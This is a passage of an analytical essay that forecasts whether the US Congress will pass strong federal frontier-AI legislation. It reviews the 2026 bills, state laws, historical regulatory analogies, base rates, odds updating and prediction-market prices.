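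### What would rules cost?

Disclosure costs a developer little compared with a limit on development. To use invented figures, suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year building models. Audits and reports that cost $50 million would add 0.5% to its spending. If a regulator took six months to approve a model that would have brought in an extra $1 billion a month, the delay would cost the developer $6 billion. This difference explains why a company might ask for disclosure rules and fight an approval requirement.

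Disclosure would cost the largest developers even less because they already do part of the work. California requires it, and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Smaller companies might find the same duties expensive. The original version of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, addressed this by setting heavier duties for larger developers.

Opponents also argue that regulation helps China. Gage writes that Leading the Future's donors believe this and think that regulation protects established companies from new competitors. The China argument has some force against limits on development, because a Chinese developer wouldn't have to follow them. It has much less force against requirements to report incidents, which hardly slow anyone down. National security can also be a reason to regulate, since a model that foreign spies can steal, or one that attacks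 American networks, is a threat to it.

DuPont faced a similar problem, so it wanted limits that also applied to its European rivals. AI companies that call for a slowdown have the same reason to want their competitors included. No treaty binds Chinese developers, but export controls on advanced chips may partly substitute for one, because the further behind Chinese companies are, the less of their lead American companies would risk by slowing down.

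Export controls on chips have had bipartisan support, though they don't always work. At hearings in early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through another company, and Huang said he hadn't known (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Congress has been tougher on what American companies sell abroad than on what they build at home, just as it was tougher on TikTok than on American social media companies.

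### States, cities and the missing regulator

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois legislators approved another frontier AI bill in spring 2026.

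A few state laws can do more to regulate AI than they could to regulate guns, because a safety framework that OpenAI publishes for California is available to everyone. A handful of companies also build nearly all the frontier models, and several of the largest have their headquarters in California. So one state's disclosure rule has nearly the effect of a national one, as long as Congress and the courts leave it in place.

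Federal attempts to override state AI laws have become steadily weaker:

| Date | Proposal | What it would have done to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Blocked enforcement of most for ten years |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Overridden many for three years |
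| December 2026 | The three main frontier bills | Left stronger state laws in place |

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and CSIS finds that states went on passing AI laws after Trump signed his. Congress's move away from overriding state laws is more surprising. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an override before Trahan agreed to one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it. Within six months, every serious frontier bill had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws.

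Leaving out an override of state laws removes the dispute that stopped the 2022 privacy bill, but it may create another. Much of the industry wants an override in return for accepting federal rules. Without one, companies would have to obey both federal and state laws, and the Republicans who wanted one national standard have less reason to vote for the bill.

Local governments can also affect AI through data centres. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. Such bans could slow the development of safe and dangerous frontier models alike.

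No agency has the authority over AI that the Environmental Protection Agency had over CFCs or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, tests models but can't write binding rules for developers. Until Congress gives some agency that power, a president who wanted strict limits would have to rely on agreements like Trump's or stretch older laws, an approach that failed with bump stocks.

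### What Congress did in 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised part of their draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, under uniform national standards. Obernolte argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

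Several senators tried to act on AI in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By September 15, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and jobs. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to propose that developers include a way to shut down their systems. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

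None of the bills had a date for a vote. Members of both parties told the Associated Press that nothing would move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished business, including the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but as of mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

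After the November elections, legislators proposed stronger bills. Hashim and colleagues identify three serious ones as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican |
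| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Government safety standards, and developer liability for unintended actions that harm third parties |
| Main obstacle | Obernolte hasn't joined the revised version | No Republican sponsor | Only one Republican sponsor, and an 18-month wait for most measures |

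The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The Commerce Secretary could also use emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. But if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of the other measures would not start until September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

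Maloy's reasons for supporting the bill suggest how it might attract other Republicans. She says companies should show they have done the necessary preparation before a powerful system goes into wide use, and she likes that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. But the bill was still a discussion draft in early December, and its sponsors were asking for comments.

All three bills would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, as the advocacy groups demanded in their September letter. FRONTIER doesn't meet the letter's demand for binding government safety standards. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. If they're right, Trump might find it harder to call the idea extreme, though he could still prefer to keep the approach informal.

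### Another stalled technology issue?

Much of US AI politics resembles what happened with social media and privacy. Members of Congress held hearings and introduced overlapping bills that did not get floor votes, while states acted and companies asked for a law on their own terms. Schiff (2026) makes the comparison in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that Congress failed on social media and is still failing.

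Bills usually fail at the stages AI legislation still has to pass. KOSA passed the Senate almost unanimously but still isn't law, and the original FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. All unfinished bills expire in early January, and new ones will need the votes of at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature. Members of the new majority may also want to add different things, from limits on data centres to protection for workers, and each addition could lose votes.

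Hashim argues that AI is different from these cases. Writing the day after the election, he expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than FRONTIER in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing. He argued that four Republican votes should be easier to find after a heavy defeat, that members no longer feared the industry's election spending, and that companies would soften their opposition because they expected a Democratic president in 2028. He also thought Trump, who hates losing, might blame his advisers and sign something he would have rejected a year earlier. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait for 2028.

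Part of this case rests on events that have already happened. In 18 months, the debate in Congress moved from a ten-year ban on state AI laws to bills that would let the government block a model. In contrast, Congress has been arguing over the same two clauses in privacy bills since at least 2019. The White House has also accepted that frontier AI needs outside checks, which it didn't do for social media.

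But the argument depends on Republicans learning the lesson Hashim wants them to learn from their defeat. They could instead blame the economy or Trump's unpopularity. After Sandy Hook, many people also thought politics had changed enough for background checks to pass. The best evidence for the optimistic view in early 2027 would be Republican senators sponsoring a frontier bill, or Obernolte returning to FRONTIER without an override. So far, strong proposals have come faster for AI than they did for privacy or social media, but AI legislation hasn't yet reached the stages where those bills failed.

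### Three kinds of rule

The five conditions look quite different for child safety, transparency and limits on frontier development.

| | Child safety | Transparency duties | Limits on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Accepts parental controls more readily than broad duties | Leading developers accept much of it, but many want to override the states | Some chief executives want a slowdown, and Leading the Future wants light rules |
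| Parties | Agree on the aim | Three sponsors from each party in July 2026 | One Republican sponsor |
| Harm | Visible, with written records | Disclosure would reveal more of it | Small incidents so far, with the worst harms still forecasts |
| Cost | Low for parental controls | Low for large developers | High |
| Other routes | States and lawsuits | Laws in California and New York | Voluntary accord, and no agency with clear authority |
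| Closest past case | Social media, and narrow privacy laws | Chemical safety reform, or the 1965 cigarette label | Nuclear licensing |

On **child safety**, AI politics most resembles social media politics, partly because Congress has put both subjects in the same bills. Congress can quickly pass rules for a specific practice, as it did with the 1998 children's privacy law and the Take It Down Act, and parental controls for chatbots are that kind of rule. A general duty to prevent harm to children would meet the same objections about free speech and lawsuits that have stopped the Kids Online Safety Act. Families' lawsuits could bring changes sooner than Congress, and written records of chatbot conversations may make these cases easier to prove than cases about a social media feed.

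Transparency requirements have already succeeded if state rules count, because California's law binds the leading developers. A federal version resembles the 2016 chemicals reform, in which companies came to support a national law after states had passed their own. It could also turn out like the 1965 cigarette label if Congress adopted weak disclosure rules and overrode stronger state ones. The December bills leave state laws alone, but a compromise with the industry might bring the override back, so the final text would matter more than whether an AI safety law passed.

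No past case closely matches limits on frontier development. CFC limits also applied to a product that a few companies made, but DuPont had something else to sell. Nuclear power is closer, because a company can't run a reactor without a federal licence, and MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. But Congress set up nuclear licensing in 1954, before any commercial nuclear plant was running, so the regulator already had its powers when Three Mile Island melted down. Supporters of AI limits are trying to create a regulator when the companies are already rich and their products are in wide use. In past cases, creating one that late has taken either a disaster or a president who wanted the law, and Trump has so far preferred a voluntary accord.

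## What probability can the record support for AI regulation?

The history of US regulation can support very different forecasts for AI, depending on which cases a forecaster counts. Congress enacted 1.4% of the measures introduced in 2023 and 2024. In Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study, policy changed within four years on 41% of the issues. Among guns, privacy, social media, ozone and tobacco, two of the five cases, or 40%, ended in strong federal rules. A bill to regulate frontier AI is a measure before Congress, a lobbying issue and an attempt to control a risky product, so all three rates apply to it.

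### One event, many base rates

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years. The death rates for 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners would all be different. Records of 50-year-old smokers who run marathons would match the customer better, but there may be only a few dozen such people. If the insurer keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only the customer.

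Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as fatal to the theory that a probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main theories of probability have versions of it, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So calling a forecast a personal judgement doesn't avoid the problem, because the judgement still depends on which facts about the case the forecaster considers.

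An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem because it makes many predictions. With 100,000 customers, it can check whether the number of deaths roughly matched what it predicted for its classes, and redraw them if not. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for many predictions at once but can't solve it for a single individual. Someone forecasting federal AI regulation is also predicting a single case, one technology in one country.

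People can also choose a reference class that gives the answer they want. In arguments about whether Congress will regulate AI, pessimists tend to cite guns, while optimists tend to cite ozone. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes a dispute over whether AI might rapidly improve itself. One blogger grouped the idea with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and of industry, and predicted another jump in economic growth. Yudkowsky said he could just as easily compare it with the origin of life. He suspected that people look for a class that supports what they already believe, then cite the outside view to make the belief look objective.

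Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the argument with a base rate, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually hadn't. Yudkowsky himself trusts a base rate when the past cases resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other. If students plan to finish their homework ten days early but keep finishing one day early, he would bet on one day.

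AI arguably passes that test, because cigarettes, rifles and refrigerator coolant don't have much in common either. But their differences also mean that five such cases are weak evidence about a sixth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks people use the term "outside view" to give weaker methods undeserved credibility. His *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists things people now call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. The evidence that the outside view improves accuracy comes from reference classes, but he guesses that only about 20% of uses involve one. He describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because it allows fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, "Congress failed on social media, so it will fail on AI" is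 an analogy.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class, so nobody can justify a percentage for it by counting past events. They say the reliability of past results is a matter of degree, since those results are a very good guide to coin tosses, a good one to car accidents and a much looser one to geopolitics. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock suggested comparing it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

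Predicting whether Congress will pass a federal AI law is more like predicting Greece's future in the euro than predicting human extinction. Congress has never passed a strong law on frontier AI, but it has considered many laws on risky products, and an AI bill would face the same 60-vote hurdle and possible veto. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt applies more strongly to forecasts of whether the law would prevent a catastrophe.

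### Counting the five cases

Guns, privacy and social media have no strong general federal rule, but 0 out of 3 doesn't show that the chance for AI is zero. A standard correction for small samples is the *rule of succession*:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The formula gives 50% when there are no cases, and moves towards the observed rate as cases accumulate. It is the right estimate if the cases are independent and the forecaster, before looking at any of them, thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

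For guns, privacy and social media, Laplace's rule of succession gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. Adding ozone and tobacco as successes more than doubles the estimate, to (2 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 43%.

Neither figure is precise. Under the formula's assumptions, after two successes in five cases, there is a 90% chance that the true success rate is between 15% and 73%.

The definition of success matters even more than the choice of cases. For guns, the table's ten-year limit starts at the Senate's 2013 vote; for privacy, at the FTC's 2000 request; for ozone, at the 1974 paper; and for tobacco, at the 1950 studies.

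| What counts as success | Cases | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong federal rule | Guns, privacy, social media | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| A strong federal rule | All five | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| A strong federal rule | All five, plus drug testing, nuclear safety, accounting, leaded petrol, acid rain and chemicals | 8 of 11 | 69% |
| A strong federal rule within ten years, if the 1978 ban on CFC sprays is enough | All except social media | 1 of 4 | 33% |
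| A strong federal rule within ten years, if it must also cover refrigeration and foam | All except social media | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Any binding federal rule, however narrow | All five | 5 of 5 | 86% |

The ten-year rows leave out social media because the first Kids Online Safety Act dates from 2022, less than ten years ago. The 69% is the least trustworthy figure in the table because the six added cases were chosen for having ended in binding rules.

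Congress has already regulated AI under the loosest definition, which counts any binding rule that touches AI, because the Take It Down Act covers intimate fakes made with AI. The disagreement is about strong rules, for which the estimates in the table range from 17% to 69%.

### From a count to a rate per Congress

Turning past delays into rates gives a more usable forecast than saying Congress will act "eventually". Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes 45 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. One law in 45 years is about 2.2% a year, or about 4% per two-year Congress. Congress wrote a CFC phase-out into law 16 years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper, which implies about 12% per Congress.

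These two rates leave out the cases where no law has passed. To include them, a forecaster can add up the years supporters waited in all five cases: 45 for tobacco, 16 for ozone, 26 for privacy, 13 for guns and 4 for social media. The total is two laws in 104 years.

| Rate taken from | Laws and years of waiting | Chance per Congress | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1 in 45 | 4% | 20% |
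| Ozone | 1 in 16 | 12% | 48% |
| Tobacco and ozone | 2 in 61 | 6% | 28% |
| All five cases | 2 in 104 | 4% | 18% |

Before any adjustment for factors specific to AI, the record suggests roughly a 4 to 12% chance of a strong frontier law during the next Congress, which runs from January 2027 to January 2029. That is much lower than the 43% from the simple count, mainly because that count has no time limit.

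The calculation is wrong to assume that a law is equally likely every year. A strong federal tobacco law had almost no chance of passing in the 1970s, came close in 1998, and had a very good chance in 2009. An average over 45 years is too high for most of those years and far too low for the last. A forecaster needs some way to tell whether the chance of an AI law in 2027 will be low or high.

### Adjusting for evidence about AI

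The usual way to add evidence to a base rate is to convert the rate to odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a forecaster observes something that is three times as likely if a law is coming as if none is. The odds triple to 3 to 4, a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or 43%.

The factor of three is illustrative. Estimating it would require knowing how often the same sign appeared before bills that passed and before bills that died. Suppose the sign is a group of Republican senators sponsoring a frontier AI bill. That would make passage more likely, but the factor can't be very large, because the Kids Online Safety Act has 76 co-sponsors from both parties and still isn't law.

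Starting from the rates per Congress, evidence that triples the odds of a strong law raises its probability from 4% to 11%, or from 12% to 29%. For such a law to be an even bet in the next Congress, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 24 for a forecaster starting at 4%, or by about seven for one starting at 12%.

Hashim's forecast of a strong law in early 2027 requires a lot of such evidence. A forecaster could reasonably think that the election result and his other reasons together justify a factor of seven. A factor of 24 is much harder to defend, because privacy and social media bills also once looked promising.

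Forecasters can adjust a probability wrongly by counting the same evidence twice or by counting only the encouraging signs. AI companies' calls for a slowdown and Anthropic's backing for a pro-regulation super PAC both reflect a split in the industry. A forecaster who gives each a factor of three and multiplies them raises a 20% chance to 69%, though together they may justify only a single factor of three. Trump's voluntary accord with the companies is a discouraging sign, because it is probably more likely if no law is coming. If it is half as likely when a law is coming, the combined factor falls from 3 to 1.5, and 20% rises only to 27%.

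Working in odds makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree. If two people start at 4% and 12%, they disagree about which past cases matter. If they both start at 12% but end at 15% and 50%, they disagree about what happened in 2026. An optimist can still choose generous factors, just as they could choose a convenient reference class. With a modest upward adjustment for AI, the record is consistent with a forecast of about 5 to 30% for a strong frontier law by January 2029. A much higher forecast has to rest mainly on current politics.

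### Do analogies improve forecasts?

People often forecast from a single past case that comes to mind. When the Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied only on a comparison with the British port of Milford Haven. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

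*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites two well-known studies of American foreign policy. Yuen Foong Khong concluded in 1992 that most early decisions in the Vietnam War rested on forecasts drawn from analogies. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May showed in 1986 how US officials misjudged what foreign leaders would do because they chose poor analogies or analysed them badly.

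Green and Armstrong tested whether a more disciplined procedure would help. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telecoms company and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and disguised the ones that had already ended. Some experts simply chose the likeliest outcome from a list. Others worked through these steps:

1. List as many similar past conflicts as possible.
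2. Write down how each one resembles the new conflict and how it differs.
3. Rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10.
4. Match the outcome of each to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict.

The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, whatever the expert personally expected.

The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports that experts relying on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with other people didn't improve accuracy.

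This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but its accuracy ranged from 8% on the takeover to 92% on the dam. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to methods at random, and they counted experts who could think of no analogies as using their own judgement. Even the better method was wrong more often than right, on disputes much simpler than a fight over a bill in Congress.

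A forecaster could still borrow the procedure. Suppose someone rates how similar five cases are to frontier AI, giving social media 8, privacy 7, tobacco 4, guns 3 and ozone 3. Using only the highest-rated case, as Green and Armstrong did, the forecaster would predict no strong federal law. Weighting every case by its rating gives the two successes, tobacco and ozone, 7 of the 25 points, or 28%. These ratings are invented, and a forecaster who rated tobacco highest would predict a strong law. But writing the ratings down makes it harder to cite one case and ignore the rest.

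Most research comparing AI with past technologies doesn't try to predict what Congress will do. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. He asked how dangerous each was, how hard it was to develop and whether it involved physical things a government could control.

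Vermeer concludes that AI partly resembles several earlier technologies but matches none of them, and that the right model depends on how it develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, nuclear controls offer useful lessons. If the risks are small, private standards bodies like those that run the internet may be enough. The hardest case is AI that is dangerous and cheap to build. For that case, he suggests looking to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on shared rules, and warns against copying US limits on encryption exports, which failed to stop the software from spreading.

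*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz argues that much of the comparison's value doesn't depend on close similarity, though critics often say software is too different from uranium for it to be useful. Researchers can use the comparison to describe rivalry between states, learn from plans that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. Finding out that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful too.

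None of those uses requires a probability. Hatz also gives reasons for caution that apply to forecasting. History happened only once, so nobody can see what a different policy would have done, and the best analogy for AI may change faster than researchers can study it. The debate in Congress has changed so much that a similarity rating from early 2025 would already need revising.

### Betting on AI legislation

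Prediction markets offer forecasts with a date and exact terms. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a chance of roughly 13%.

Traders have priced several questions about federal AI law, and the terms are narrower in some ways and broader in others than "Congress regulates AI". Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the official rules for one such contract, requires a new law that does at least one of four things to products using large language models:

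- forbids their creation
- limits how developers train them, for example by restricting data or size
- prevents their use for certain purposes, such as dealing with customers
- restricts Americans' use of foreign models, or sales of American ones abroad.

A law that only required audits and incident reports, like the original FRONTIER Act, probably wouldn't count. A ban on one minor use of chatbots would count, and so would a new export restriction on AI software, even if it didn't limit what American companies build at home.

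The Take It Down Act shows how much a contract's wording matters. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025), the page for a similar contract, explains that the act didn't count because it regulates the publication of fake images, not the creation, training or use of language models. The contract traded at one cent near the end of the year. On Polymarket, a larger rival to Kalshi, a question about an AI safety bill in 2025 also ended without a qualifying law. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* lists "Yes" at 0% after it closed.

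Polymarket then opened a market on the same question, with a deadline of December 31, 2026. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces the terms, which cover a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems, limits on training and limits on use. Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) reports a price of 13 cents on May 30, and ClearMarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reports 9 cents a few days later.

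These prices are close to the 4 to 12% per Congress that the record gives, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The market covered about 13 months rather than two years and would have paid out for even a narrow restriction on use. Struct counted only 597 traders and less than $100,000 in total trading, so the prices reflect the opinions of a small group. Both prices also predate the summer's incidents and the November elections.

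Traders thought a federal override of state AI laws was more likely. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, traders in *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance at 24% earlier in 2026. The terms were very broad, so a law that only penalised states for regulating AI would count, as would one that overrode only some kinds of state AI rules. Manifold traders gave a law that might weaken regulation about twice the chance that Polymarket traders gave one that would strengthen it. The two markets had different questions and terms, but the gap fits a Congress that had spent much of the previous year debating an override.

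A more useful question for the next Congress is whether, by January 3, 2029, a federal law will require developers of the most advanced models to meet binding safety standards or get government approval before release. This excludes export controls, rules about fake images and disclosure requirements. It matches the strong rule people usually have in mind, and anyone could check the answer.

### Would a law be enough?

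A law could settle all of these bets without preventing the harm. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, describes how Congress regulated steamboats three times before it had a system that worked. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed a safety law that July. It required inspections but didn't define what made a boiler safe, and left local judges to choose the inspectors. The judges knew little about steamboats, and most people who did had a financial interest in the industry.

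In July 1852 the Henry Clay burned on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats. Congress passed a second law 33 days later, with detailed standards for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the Sultana, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, probably killing more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service with the power to write its own rules until 1871.

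A prediction in 1837 that Congress would soon regulate steamboats would have come true within a year, but Congress took more than three decades to make them safe. The 1838 act may still have met its modest stated aim of "better" security for passengers, according to the law review note. Similarly, Congress required a weak warning label on tobacco 44 years before it gave the FDA authority to regulate it.

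AI laws can also fall short because the technology they describe changes quickly. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of that much training would drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill let a state agency change the computing threshold but not lower the cost threshold. A forecaster would have scored it as a strong rule on the day it passed, even though it would eventually have stopped covering new models trained with the same amount of computing.

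People could judge the steamboat laws because boats kept exploding and newspapers counted the dead. Supporters of a new law could point to each wreck as evidence that the last one had failed. An AI law meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened would be harder to judge, because a decade without one could mean that the law worked or that the danger had been small. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no reference class for whether such a law works.
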